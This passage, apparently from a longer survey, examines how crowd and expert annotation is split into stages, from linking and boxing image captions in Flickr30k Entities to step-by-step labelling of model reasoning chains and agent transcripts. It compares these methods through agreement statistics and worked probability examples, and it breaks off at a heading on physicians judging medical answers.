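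Transitivity saves more questions in longer chains. With three matching records, it saves one question out of three. Wang, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Transitive Relations for Crowdsourced Joins*, used it to find duplicate records in databases. One publication appeared in 102 records, which make 5,151 pairs, but 101 questions are enough to link them all. The order of the questions also matters, because two "no" answers imply nothing about the remaining pair. If neither the bride nor the woman is the groom, the bride may or may not be the woman. Wang and colleagues therefore ask about the most likely matches first.

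With transitivity, one wrong answer can lead to several wrong deductions. In a Mechanical Turk test on publication records, transitivity reduced the number of 20-question batches from 1,465 to 52, but the F-measure, which combines false and missed matches into a score where 100% is perfect, fell from 79.83% to 74.25%. Product records had few duplicates, so both changes were smaller. The batches fell from 158 to 144 and the F-measure from 80.14% to 79.71%.

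In *Select Your Questions Wisely*, Yalavarthi, Ke and Khan (2017) point out that $n-1$ questions can link $n$ records, but only if the answers are right. They found average error rates of up to 25% even among workers with good track records. To correct for this, they ask extra questions where the current grouping has the weakest support.

### The 200-image test

Plummer and colleagues tried something similar on 200 images. They first had workers judge every pair several times to produce a set of gold chains, then collected the answers again using four strategies. The exhaustive strategy asks about every pair once, and the greedy strategy uses transitivity as in the wedding example.

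The "plus" version of each strategy also looks for contradictions. For example, two workers might link "man" to different people, one to the groom and the other to the bride. More workers then answer the questions involved until there is a consensus.

| Strategy | Questions needed | Gold links matched | Gold chains matched | False links | Missed links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 100% | 95.03% | 81.84% | 4.92% | 4.70% |
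| Greedy | 57.00% | 94.46% | 81.55% | 5.74% | 4.99% |
| Exhaustive plus | 119.74% | 98.33% | 90.67% | 1.04% | 2.28% |
| Greedy plus | 66.94% | 96.40% | 86.07% | 3.14% | 4.05% |

Greedy plus matched more gold chains than the exhaustive strategy, which asks about every pair once, and it used a third fewer questions. Plummer and colleagues chose it for the whole dataset. The improvement came from resolving contradictions, since the greedy strategy alone was no better than the exhaustive one. Resolving contradictions took extra questions, but transitivity made a larger number unnecessary. Exhaustive plus was the most accurate, but it needed 79% more questions than greedy plus.

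Scores are much lower for chains than for links because one wrong link can spoil a whole chain. The gold chains also came from crowd workers, so a misreading shared by most workers would count as correct.

### Why false links do more harm than missed ones

If workers fail to link "man" to the groom, someone will later draw a second box around the same person. This wastes a little money, but software can detect that the two boxes overlap almost completely and merge them.

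Suppose a worker wrongly links "man" to "a bride". The people who draw boxes see only the longest phrase in each chain, so they would see "a bride" and draw a box around her. "Man" would get the same box, and nobody in the later sub-tasks would look at that phrase again.

Chain verification therefore checks only for false links. One worker sees all the phrases in a chain and says whether they refer to the same thing. Workers checked 123,758 chains and rejected 9.8%. Software then broke each rejected chain into groups of phrases with the same last word.

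This repair is crude. It would remove "man" from the bride's chain, but it would also remove "woman", and it couldn't separate two different men whom both captions call "a man". Still, most of the errors it causes are missed links, which are the less serious mistake.

### One photograph through the box stage

Plummer and colleagues show the finished boxes for the wedding photograph but not the workers' individual answers, so the answers here are invented to illustrate the rules.

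Two of the captions mention the reception. In the box requirement sub-task, a worker says that no box is possible because a reception is an event. A second worker then gets the same question, and a third does if the first two disagree. Once two workers agree that there is nothing to draw, the reception is dropped. One "yes" is enough to keep the cake in the process. Phrases about people skip this sub-task because they almost always need boxes.

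"A couple" goes straight to drawing:

1. A worker draws one box around both people.
2. Another worker rejects it in the quality check, because people who are easy to tell apart need a box each. The phrase goes back to drawing.
3. The next worker draws a box around the bride, and it passes the quality check.
4. In the coverage check, a worker says that a box is missing. One vote is enough to send the phrase back.
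5. Someone draws a box around the groom, and it passes.
6. A coverage worker says that the set is complete. A second worker has to confirm this, but disagrees. A third sides with the first, and the phrase is finished.

If the third worker had sided with the second, the phrase would have returned to the drawing step. The next worker there might have seen nothing left to draw and sent it back to the coverage check, so a phrase could repeat this loop many times.

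The coverage rule favours sending a phrase back over marking it finished. Workers answered 89.2% of the coverage gold questions correctly. If they are equally accurate on complete and incomplete sets, and their errors are independent, the rule sends back about 12% of complete sets but passes only about 2% of incomplete ones. That seems reasonable, because an unnecessary return takes a few seconds, while an incomplete set that passes would stay incomplete. The quality check has no such protection. One worker decides, and the coverage workers only look for missing boxes, so a bad box that one person accepts can end up in the dataset.

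At the end, software compares boxes by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It merges most pairs that score at least 0.8, so the couple's two boxes become the same as the bride's and the groom's. This removed 19.8% of all boxes, or about 68,000. Software also merged chains that pointed to exactly the same boxes, which removed 5.9% of the chains and repaired many missed links. It couldn't repair missed links between phrases without boxes, such as the two mentions of the reception.

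### Gold questions and trusted workers

Workers had to have completed at least 500 earlier tasks with 95% accuracy and to pass a test for each sub-task. At first, Plummer and colleagues also made 20% of the questions gold questions and rejected the jobs of workers who did badly on them. This worked for the two linking sub-tasks and the box requirement, but not for the other three, where workers who had passed the test still did badly.

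| Sub-task | Jobs rejected, other workers | Accuracy needed to be trusted | Average accuracy of trusted workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference link | 2% (with chain verification) | 80% | 90.6% (with chain verification) |
| Chain verification | 2% (with coreference link) | 83% | 90.6% (with coreference link) |
| Box requirement | under 1% | 83% | 88.4% |
| Box drawing | 38.3% | 70% | 82.4% |
| Box quality | 52.7% | 78% | 88.0% |
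| Box coverage | 35.4% | 80% | 89.2% |

A stricter entry test made little difference. Paying for bad work was expensive, and refusing to pay would have put people off the task, so Plummer and colleagues drew up a list of trusted workers. A newcomer's first 30 items were all gold questions. Anyone who scored above the threshold joined the list and moved on to ordinary work with only 2% gold questions. They stayed on the list as long as their accuracy held up. After this change, Plummer and colleagues rejected almost no jobs.

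The new method still uses gold questions, but most of them come at the start. Over 1,000 items, a worker would answer about 50 gold questions instead of 200. Workers who leave before about 160 items answer more gold questions than under the old method, so the new one suits large projects where workers stay.

It also relies on workers being consistent. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* supports this assumption, finding that workers' quality changes little after a brief learning period and that a few early tasks predict it. Thirty questions are still a rather noisy test. With a threshold of 80%, someone who is right 90% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, but someone who is right 70% of the time still has a 16% chance. The occasional gold questions that come later help catch workers who passed by luck.

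Gold questions can still help with drawing boxes. In another box-drawing project, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, researchers compared several standard methods of quality control. The only one that helped was gold questions that told workers how accurate they were as they went along, and refined versions of this method improved box accuracy by 7%. Gold questions seem to work differently when they are used to teach workers than when they are used to decide whose work to accept, as Plummer and colleagues used them.

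### Phrases that kept going round

About 4,000 items needed extra review at the end. In some, the software had picked out phrases wrongly. Others had cycled repeatedly through the box requirement or coverage sub-tasks, which Plummer and colleagues took as a sign that workers disagreed. The researchers themselves reviewed the images with the most serious errors.

Cycling is a cheap signal of disagreement because it comes from answers the requester has already paid for. But it doesn't show whether the cause is careless workers or an ambiguous phrase. Workers are told to draw separate boxes around people who are clearly distinguishable and are allowed to draw one box around a crowd, so even careful workers could disagree about a dozen guests at the back of a room. Cycling would also miss an ambiguous phrase if the first few workers happened to read it the same way. Whatever the cause of any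 disagreement, the dataset keeps one final set of boxes per chain.

### The errors that remained

Plummer and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of phrases have errors from the software that picked them out, and that fewer than 1% of chains have linking errors. Yet about 8% of images contain an error, because each image has over 16 phrases and over 7 chains on average.

That gives an image about 24 chances for an error. If each had the full 1% error rate, independently of the others, 21% of images would contain at least one error. If only 8% of images do, the error rate is about 0.35% with independent errors, or higher if several errors tend to fall in the same images.

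The estimate of under 1% may be optimistic. In the 200-image test, greedy plus failed to reproduce 14% of the gold chains. Chain verification, merging and the final review must have fixed some of these, but that would be a large drop. Plummer and colleagues describe their error analysis only as a combination of automated tools and manual methods, so it's hard to tell how many errors it missed.

Two of their examples show how mistakes got through. In one caption, the software treated "the middle of a blue play area" as a single phrase, although the middle and the play area are different regions. Workers linked the phrase to "a field of blue" in another caption, and no box could be right for both. None of the six sub-tasks let workers correct a phrase, so they could only leave a comment. In the other example, four captions call a musician's instrument "a strange pipe", "a tube", "an electrical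 instrument" and "an instrument". These phrases ended up in three chains, and the usual repair failed because the box for "a tube" was too small to merge with the others.

### Was splitting worth it?

The box stage adapts a workflow that Su, Deng and Fei-Fei designed for photographs known to contain a particular kind of object, such as a raccoon (*Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection*, 2012). One worker draws a box around a raccoon, a second checks the quality of the box, and a third checks whether any raccoons still need boxes. Both checks are yes/no questions, so gold questions can control their quality, and the second worker's check controls the quality of the drawing. Su and colleagues inspected 2,000 images and found that 97.9% had a box around every target object and that 99.2% of the boxes were accurate.

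They argue that splitting the task saves worker time. Drawing a box took 50.8 seconds on average, a quality check 21.9 and a coverage check 15.3, for a total of 88.0 seconds per box. Having two people draw every box to see whether they agreed would take at least 116.9 seconds per box, including a coverage check.

However, the 88.0 figure allows for only one drawing per box, and workers rejected 38% of the boxes. If the times are per attempt, an accepted box takes about 1.6 drawings and 1.6 quality checks, for a total of about 132 seconds. That is more than the 116.9 seconds for the alternative of drawing twice, but some of those drawings would also be bad. At the same rejection rate, getting two good ones would take about 3.2 attempts, or about 179 seconds. So checking still seems to take less time than drawing twice, although this is only arithmetic, and Su and colleagues also calculated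 the time for the alternative rather than running it.

Checking was much harder for the *Flickr30k* workers. Su and colleagues accepted 89.9% of the quality-checking jobs and 95.0% of the coverage-checking jobs, while Plummer and colleagues rejected about half of their quality-checking jobs and a third of their coverage-checking jobs. The standards may have differed, but so did the yes/no questions the workers answered. A worker looking for raccoons doesn't have to read anything, but one checking the boxes for "a couple" has to understand the caption and work out which people it describes.

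Plummer and colleagues didn't run an unsplit version of the task, in which one worker would get the photograph and all five captions, group the phrases and draw every box. Their 200-image test only compares ways of choosing questions within the already split task. The dataset shows that a staged protocol can produce accurate annotations on a large scale, but not whether trusted workers doing the whole job would have produced better or worse ones for the same money.

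### Describing first and linking later

The stages came in a different order for Visual Genome, a dataset of 108,249 photographs. Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Connecting Language and Vision Using Crowdsourced Dense Image Annotations*, first had workers mark and describe regions of each photograph until it had 50 descriptions. Other workers then picked out the objects in each description and drew boxes around them. The last stage was identifying which boxes showed the same object.

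With 50 overlapping descriptions, the same boy could easily get several boxes. Krishna and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing workers the objects that others had already boxed, and later by asking workers to confirm that two heavily overlapping boxes showed the same object. Duplicates remained, and Plummer and colleagues note that "a boy wearing jeans" and "this is a little boy" may have separate boxes even when they describe the same child. *Scene Graph Generation by Iterative Message Passing* (2017) describes a manual cleanup of the dataset that, for the average image, merged 5.4 duplicate boxes, deleted 7.4 others and corrected 22 boxes or names, reducing the number of objects from 38 to 25.

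The order of the stages probably contributed to the duplicates, but it can't be the only cause. Plummer and colleagues linked phrases first and still had to merge away a fifth of their boxes, even with only five captions per image. Krishna and colleagues also started with descriptions for a good reason. Workers asked to list objects and relationships directly tended to give easy ones, like a man wearing a shirt, whereas workers writing freely began with the most important parts of the picture.

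### When a model does the drawing

A model can now do most of the drawing. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built a dataset of masks, which trace an object's exact outline instead of putting a rectangle around it. A model proposes masks for a phrase such as "striped cat". One check is whether each mask is good, and another is whether every striped cat has one. These are essentially the quality and coverage checks that Su and colleagues used. When the set of masks is incomplete, a person corrects it.

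People did all the checking at first. Carion and colleagues then used the human verdicts to train language models to do both checks, which roughly doubled the speed of the process and left people to work on the hardest cases.

Checking is even more attractive when a model makes the first draft. In *Affordance2Action* (2026), reviewers spent 10.4 seconds checking and, where needed, correcting a model-made mask, compared with about 90 seconds to draw one from scratch. These times don't measure whether the masks are equally good, and a reviewer may accept a plausible outline that they wouldn't have drawn themselves.

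Carion and colleagues also treat ambiguity differently from Plummer and colleagues. Careful people can disagree about whether "mirror" includes the frame, or about which rooms are "cozy". Carion and colleagues therefore collected annotations from three experts for their test data and changed the scoring to accept more than one valid interpretation. A model doesn't lose points for leaving out the frame if one of the experts also left it out.

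## Labelling model reasoning step by step

A reasoning chain is harder to divide than a photograph, because each step can depend on the steps before it. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had three language models answer questions that need several steps of reasoning, then had people label every step. Their dataset, REVEAL, has 1,226 answers with about 4,200 steps in total. Some of the questions combine facts from Wikipedia, some test knowledge of sport, and some ask for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

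### Separating logic from facts

Annotators have to check the penguin answer's sentence about the Arctic against a source, and its egg argument against the sentences before it. Jacovi and colleagues call these checks attribution and logic, and argue that the two ways of thinking interfere with each other. Attribution requires close reading of one paragraph alone, while logic requires using background knowledge to look for gaps in the whole argument.

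They therefore wrote two separate tasks:

- **Logic:** The annotator sees the question and the whole chain. For each step, the annotator says whether it is relevant, whether it brings in new information, makes an inference or does both, and whether any inference follows from what came before. Annotators assume that every stated fact is true.
- **Attribution:** The annotator compares one step with one Wikipedia paragraph and says whether the paragraph supports the step fully, supports it partially, contradicts it or leaves it unsupported. The work on a step ends with full support, a contradiction or a third paragraph.

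The attribution task depends on the logic task only to identify the steps that bring in new information, since no other steps need a source. Different people can therefore do the two tasks, and after the pilot rounds some annotators worked on only one.

The attribution screen still showed the question and the other steps, so splitting the task narrowed only what annotators had to decide.

### California and Texas

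Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the split with a model's answer about whether California or Texas has more people. The logic verdict on step 3 comes from their paper. The other verdicts here follow from their definitions, assuming the Wikipedia paragraphs contain the 2020 census counts of 29.1 million for Texas and 39.5 million for California.

| Step | Logic task | Attribution task |
|---|---|---|
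| 1. Texas has 39.53 million people | New fact, assumed true | Contradicted |
| 2. California has 39.24 million people | New fact, assumed true | Depends how strict the annotator is |
| 3. So Texas has more people | Correct | Not asked |
| 4. So the answer is Texas | Correct | Not asked |

The chain fails because of step 1. A developer can see that the model compared the two numbers properly but had the wrong number for Texas.

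Without the split, someone who knows that Texas is smaller might mark step 3 wrong, while someone who only compares the two numbers might mark it right. Because the instructions say to assume the facts, both should label the step "correct" even though it is false. "Correct" here means only that the step follows from the assumed facts.

The label "unsupported" is similarly narrow. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. For 13 of those, the paragraph was relevant but the annotator would have needed further knowledge, such as what "ACM" stands for.

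### How far the annotators agreed

Thirteen English-speaking annotators did most of the labelling. Five people labelled each item in each task, and they had to justify their labels in their own words. Jacovi and colleagues used three pilot rounds to select and train annotators and improve the tasks, and discarded the labels from those rounds. Labelling took 300 to 600 seconds per step. If that is one person's time, the five annotators together spent about one and a half to three hours on an average answer of 3.4 steps.

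Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic, well below the usual minimum of 0.67. Imbalanced labels may have lowered the logic figure, since 87.5% of logic steps were correct. Imbalance explains the attribution figure less well, since about 44% of steps had full support and 39% had none.

Jacovi and colleagues put 18% of the answers into a separate set, REVEAL-Open, because each had at least one step with no label that three annotators agreed on. Only about 250 steps, or 6% of the total, were contested in this way.

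The threshold is easy to meet for logic, where the only verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect". If all five annotators give a verdict, at least three will always agree, so even a 3–2 split counts as settled. A logic step could count as contested only if someone gave no verdict, perhaps because they thought the step made no inference, or if fewer than five people labelled it. The released data include all five labels, so other researchers can set a stricter threshold.

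Jacovi and colleagues didn't have anyone label the same steps in one combined task, so their figures can't show whether splitting the task raised agreement. Without the split, agreement might have been even lower, or the same.

Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee agreement. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight annotators rated steps separately for relevance, arithmetic, consistency and overall correctness. Agreement varied widely, even on arithmetic, and even though the researchers had clarified the guidelines after a pilot. This study also lacks a control, because the same people gave all four ratings. Their overall rating may differ from the one they would have given if asked only for that.

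### What they disagreed about

Jacovi and colleagues read every contested step along with its labels and written justifications, and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into 13 categories. A step can fall into several categories. The table leaves out three minor ones.

| Likely cause | Share of 199 attribution steps | Share of 52 logic steps |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge or everyday inference | 26% | 15% |
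| Boundaries between the labels | 24% | – |
| Specialised knowledge | 13% | 8% |
| Approximation without enough hedging | 13% | – |
| Unclear reference | 13% | 31% |
| Averages and ranges | 10% | – |
| Different time frames | 10% | 2% |
| Calculation or units | – | 42% |
| Invalid inference in an earlier step | 0.5% | 29% |
| Relevance | – | 23% |

Some annotators used world knowledge to fill in things that others wanted to see in writing. For example, they might disagree about whether a paragraph that describes an animal's prey supports calling the animal a predator. Annotators also had trouble with the boundary between "partially" and "unsupported". The instructions distinguish the two by whether the missing information is important, and annotators can easily differ about that.

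These causes of disagreement seem to need different remedies. A calculation usually has a right answer, so a calculator might settle many of those disputes. Merging two labels would end disputes over the boundary between them. Neither remedy would settle whether Jonathan Nolan directed *Westworld*, because the title could mean the film or the television series. Adding five more annotators wouldn't resolve that ambiguity either, though it would give a better estimate of how many people think of the film.

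Jacovi and colleagues suspect that clearer instructions and annotators who know the subject would reduce some of the disagreement, but they didn't test this. The categories are their own interpretation of what went wrong, based on the written justifications. With labels alone, they would have seen a 2–2–1 split and had to guess the reason for it.

### Why steps after an error have no clear label

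Nearly a third of the contested logic steps came after an invalid inference. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use an example to explain why such steps are hard to label. A solution calculates that $x = 2$ when it should be 3, then does valid algebra with the wrong value. If the next step is $x + 5 = 7$, it follows from the previous step but is false in the problem the model was asked to solve.

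Projects differ on how to label the steps that come after an error. In REVEAL, a step that relies on a false fact can still be correct, but a step that follows an incorrect inference has no defined logic label. *AutoPRM* (2024) counts every step after the first significant error as incorrect, even if the step is unrelated to it. Several other projects avoid the question by having annotators stop at the first error.

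*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) used this rule for the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset. At least three people without special expertise checked each of 1,200 chains on four mechanical tasks. Alpha was 0.979 for sorting words alphabetically, 0.984 for arithmetic, 0.996 for logical deduction and 0.998 for keeping track of shuffled objects.

Stopping early may explain part of the gap between these figures and REVEAL's, because it removes steps that people are likely to disagree about. But Tyen and colleagues also chose tasks in which mistakes would be unambiguous, such as sorting a list, where nobody has to decide whether a missing word is important.

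Despite this near-perfect agreement, some of the labels may be wrong. In the arithmetic task, 255 chains had wrong final answers, but the annotators found mistakes in only 238 chains. So at least 17 chains had a wrong answer and no recorded mistake. The annotators may have missed the same mistakes, or the automatic check, which required an exact match, may have rejected right answers in an unexpected format.

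### PRM800K and ProcessBench

Two influential datasets apply the first-error rule to mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built PRM800K to train reward models, which score a model's outputs. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test whether models can find errors.

| | PRM800K | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions | 3,400 solutions |
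| Unit | One line, from a model trained to write one step per line | One paragraph, after a model redrew the breaks |
| Label | Positive, neutral or negative for each step | Position of the first error, or no error |
| Stopping rule | First negative step, in the main phase | First error |
| Annotators | People who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time in a 30-question test | People with doctoral-level mathematics who passed an exam |
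| Help provided | Final answer | Final answer and a reference solution |
| Disagreement | Neutral label, and gold questions throughout | Three out of at most five people must agree, or the solution is discarded |

The choice of unit to label matters because models divide their work inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions were split into many short fragments, while others put several arguments in one paragraph. If a paragraph contains two mistakes, annotators who notice different ones will mark the same paragraph and appear to agree.

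In the first phase of PRM800K, labellers compared several possible versions of each step and could write their own when all of them were bad. This was slow and repetitive, and it produced only about 5% of the data. In the main phase, labellers went through complete solutions, stopping at the first step they rated negative. Most of these solutions had wrong final answers but scored highly under the current reward model. Since labellers also saw the right answer, they usually knew that the solution contained a mistake.

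Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two ways. In the body of the paper, it indicates ambiguity, for instance when a step is subtly misleading. In the summary of the labelling instructions, it means a step that is correct and reasonable but doesn't make progress. Because the label covers two quite different kinds of step, the neutral labels aren't a reliable record of where careful people would disagree. The gold questions don't provide such a record either, since they compare labellers with the researchers rather than with each other.

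A reward model trained on the step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of a set of test problems, more than a model trained on whether final answers were right. However, the second model's labels came mostly from automatic checks of the final answer, and the two training sets differed in other ways. A more controlled comparison used a large reward model in place of human labellers. So neither comparison shows that people judge steps more reliably than they judge whole solutions.

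### What ProcessBench left out

Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one method. Zheng and colleagues provided them because even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem. Reference solutions made the work easier, but agreement still fell as the problems got harder.

| Problems | First three agreed (solutions with an error) | First three agreed (sound solutions) | Solutions with a right answer that contained an error |
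|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 67% | 96% | 4% |
| MATH (competition) | 59% | 92% | 19% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad) | 53% | 85% | 32% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 48% | 80% | 52% |

On the hardest problems, about half of the solutions that reached the right answer contained an error (last column), which is a good reason to check the individual steps.

Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, and their agreement figures cover only the ones they kept. The first three annotators agreed on 66% of the kept solutions, which is about 46% of all the solutions labelled.

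Some of the discarded solutions surely had errors. If two people choose step 3, two choose step 4 and one chooses step 6, all five think the solution has an error, but ProcessBench drops it because they disagree about where. This is reasonable for a test that needs one right answer, but it removes many of the cases where the error is hardest to find, so we can learn little from test scores about performance on those cases. REVEAL-Open keeps its contested answers available for study.

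### What stopping at the first error saves and loses

Stopping at the first mistake saves more labels when the model makes mistakes more often. If each step in a ten-step chain has an independent 5% chance of being flawed, an annotator who makes no mistakes labels 8.0 steps on average. If the chance is 20%, the average falls to 4.5. Lightman and colleagues add that when there is no simple final answer to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. Labelling the steps up to that mistake then takes little more work than judging the whole solution.

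Annotation that stops at the first mistake doesn't show whether the model recovers. In an example from Tyen and colleagues, a model sorting four words leaves out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step and puts it back in the fifth, so the final list is right. The annotation ends at the fourth step, so it doesn't record the repair. It would also miss a second, unrelated mistake later on.

The rule also makes voting less useful. Suppose again that Ana wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and misses 30% of flawed ones, and that the only flaw is in step 7. To find it, she has to get past six sound steps without a false alarm and then notice the flaw, which happens with probability

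$$0.95^6 \times 0.7 \approx 0.51.$$

If three people like Ana each name the first error they find, at least two will name step 7 only 52% of the time. If they label every step and the majority decides each one, step 7 will be the first flagged step with probability

$$0.99275^6 \times 0.784 \approx 0.75.$$

The difference between stopping at the first error and labelling every step comes from false alarms. Someone who wrongly flags step 2 and stops never judges step 7, so their vote is missing if the real error is there. Labelling every step costs more and requires a rule for steps that depend on earlier mistakes, but a requester who already pays three people per chain might locate errors more accurately by letting them continue.

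### Labelling every step of a hard proof

The models behind these datasets now look weak, and newer projects label longer and harder reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 52 people label all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The problems came from recent Olympiads and similar competitions, and 35 of the annotators had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators could consult official solutions and use software and language models as aids.

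Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took another 63, for a total of over 16 minutes per step. Each solution went through one round of labelling, then three rounds of review to resolve disagreements. This process is good for reaching one careful verdict, but it is poorly suited to measuring how often experts disagree when they work alone.

Pandit and colleagues count any step that relies on an earlier mistake as incorrect. If a model writes that $1 + 1 = 3$ and then adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong. This rule avoids the gap left by stopping early, but it makes errors harder to count. Their percentages imply that 158 of the 200 solutions had at least one incorrect step, and that there were 780 incorrect steps in total. Each of those 158 solutions has one first error, so the other 622 incorrect labels are on later steps. The labels don't separate new mistakes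 from inherited ones, so a proof with one early mistake could get as many incorrect labels as a proof with eight independent mistakes.

Omissions are another problem. The annotation guidelines acknowledge that when a proof forgets to consider a case, there is no concrete step to mark.

### Which error comes first

Even the location of the first error depends on what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a model trained to flag the first step that lacks a justification, but ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. By the last recorded stage of training, the model placed 379 flags earlier than ProcessBench's labels. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference in definitions explains most of the model's shortfall on the benchmark, but notes that nobody has checked the early flags.

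Other projects use definitions that ignore minor gaps. In *FaithSieve* (2026), mathematics PhD annotators mark the earliest step that introduces a "material proof break". If they disagree, they examine together how later steps depend on the disputed claim. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), annotators record every relevant issue up to the first fatal error instead of stopping at the first small defect.

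These definitions are probably closer to how mathematicians read proofs, but they save annotators less work. An annotator can't tell whether a gap in step 3 is fatal without reading on to see whether step 5 fills it.

Experts who grade a whole proof don't have to say which step is wrong. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts used marking schemes to score proofs from 0 to 7. Two experts independently graded over 40% of the proofs and discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. Two graders could give the same proof a 3 while blaming different steps, so agreement might be higher on whole proofs only because the scores don't show disagreements about individual steps.

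### Long agent transcripts

Step labels are also spreading to agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Their transcripts can be much longer than a proof, and it's less clear what counts as a step, which might be a message, a tool call or a whole job handed to another agent. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, complain that every study of agent failures builds its own labelling tool, and that existing tools don't clearly define the smallest unit.

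People can still agree fairly well on some of these labels. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labelled every step of each transcript and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. Finding the step that made a task fail can be harder. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for this step on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, but 0.67 on software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Both figures overstate agreement because they cover only transcripts on which at least two of the three annotators chose the same step.

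An agent's mistake may also go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose an agent copies the wrong total into a spreadsheet in step 4 and emails it to a client in step 30. One annotator might mark step 4 as the error and another step 30, and both choices would be reasonable. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators label the root cause separately from the first step where the failure becomes visible. The split seems sensible, but the reported kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 measure agreement on whether the agent completed the task, so they don't show whether people agree on either step.

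Because long transcripts take a lot of work to read, some projects have a model draft the labels. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), which covers 1,794 transcripts and over 63,000 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and two people reviewed each failed run. Agreement between the reviewers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. They worked separately but started from the same draft, so they automatically agreed on any label that neither of them changed.

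In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a model's labels on 25 transcripts. On average, they agreed with the model on 95.7% of labels and with each other on 92.6%. The paper concludes that the model's labels are about as good as an expert's.

The experts may have agreed mostly because they accepted the model's draft labels, since their corrections usually differed. Each expert changed an average of 4.3% of the labels, so two experts would agree on at least 91.4% even if they never made the same correction. They actually agreed on 92.6%. If both averages cover the same labels, two experts made the same correction on at most 0.6% of labels, or about one in seven of the corrections each expert made.

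## Experiments comparing whole-answer and piecewise judging

*Soylent*, *Flickr30k Entities* and REVEAL had no comparison group that did the same job without splitting it, but a few experiments have had people do comparable work both whole and in pieces.

The simplest of these experiments involved no judging. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) gave each of 110 crowd workers one of three jobs: adding up ten prices on a receipt, sorting seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained, or transcribing about 30 seconds of an audiobook. Everyone did their job four times, whole and split, each with and without interruptions. In the split versions, people added one price at a time to a running total, compared two lines at a time, or transcribed five short clips.

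People made fewer mistakes when the work was split. For uninterrupted arithmetic, the share of wrong totals in the fitted model was 10% for the whole task and 5% for the split one. That is a difference of about two people out of 42, so the evidence that splitting reduces mistakes comes from the three jobs together. On average, 77% of participants preferred the split version.

Splitting also made the work slower overall. Cheng and colleagues say that it added about 42 seconds to uninterrupted arithmetic, although their fitted model gives 19 seconds. Transcription took about the same time either way, probably because people given the whole recording were already pausing it. Interruptions slowed people who were adding up the whole receipt, but across the three jobs there was only weak evidence that split work is less affected by interruptions ($p < 0.10$).

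These jobs have right answers, and the parts add up to the whole. The split arithmetic task also made people write down a running total, which may account for some of the improvement. Judging a model's output has no obvious equivalent of the running total. There is often no right answer to score people against either, so experiments on judging mostly measure agreement.

### Faithfulness of long summaries

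*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied whether people agree more about a summary's faithfulness when they judge it in pieces. A summary is faithful if the source document states or clearly implies everything in the summary. In the paper's survey of research on long summaries, 37 papers had people judge whole summaries and only 6 used smaller units.

The researchers used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers, typically a little over 200 words long. Three annotators rated each whole summary. Three annotators also judged every clause as faithful or unfaithful, and the summary's score was the share of clauses judged faithful. The researchers chose clauses because single sentences often contained several claims.

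The table shows the standard deviation between annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with limits on copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The largest improvement is the hardest to interpret. The whole-summary ratings for the stories came from an earlier study, so the annotators may have differed as well as the method. The earlier annotators also rated on a scale from 1 to 100, with no rule for how many points to deduct for an error, so Ana might give a summary 60 and Ben 80 even if they noticed the same errors. Annotators don't have to decide how much to deduct when the score comes from counting clauses.

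Averaging also brings scores together. A summary of this length probably has about 20 clauses. Suppose Ana and Ben label them at random, each calling a clause faithful 80% of the time. The standard deviation of their scores would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.09,$$

or 9 points out of 100. That is less than any of the whole-summary figures, even though Ana and Ben agree about individual clauses no more than chance would predict. A small spread between scores therefore doesn't show that annotators found the same errors.

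A separate test by Krishna and colleagues gives better evidence that annotators can judge individual clauses reliably. They planted errors in 50 clauses of human-written summaries and mixed in 50 summaries without planted errors. Annotators were right 93% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.71. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, but the test at least measures agreement on the clauses themselves.

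Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order. The piecewise scores had narrower confidence intervals, which is useful for comparing systems even if the narrowing is partly due to averaging.

### Physicians judging medical answers

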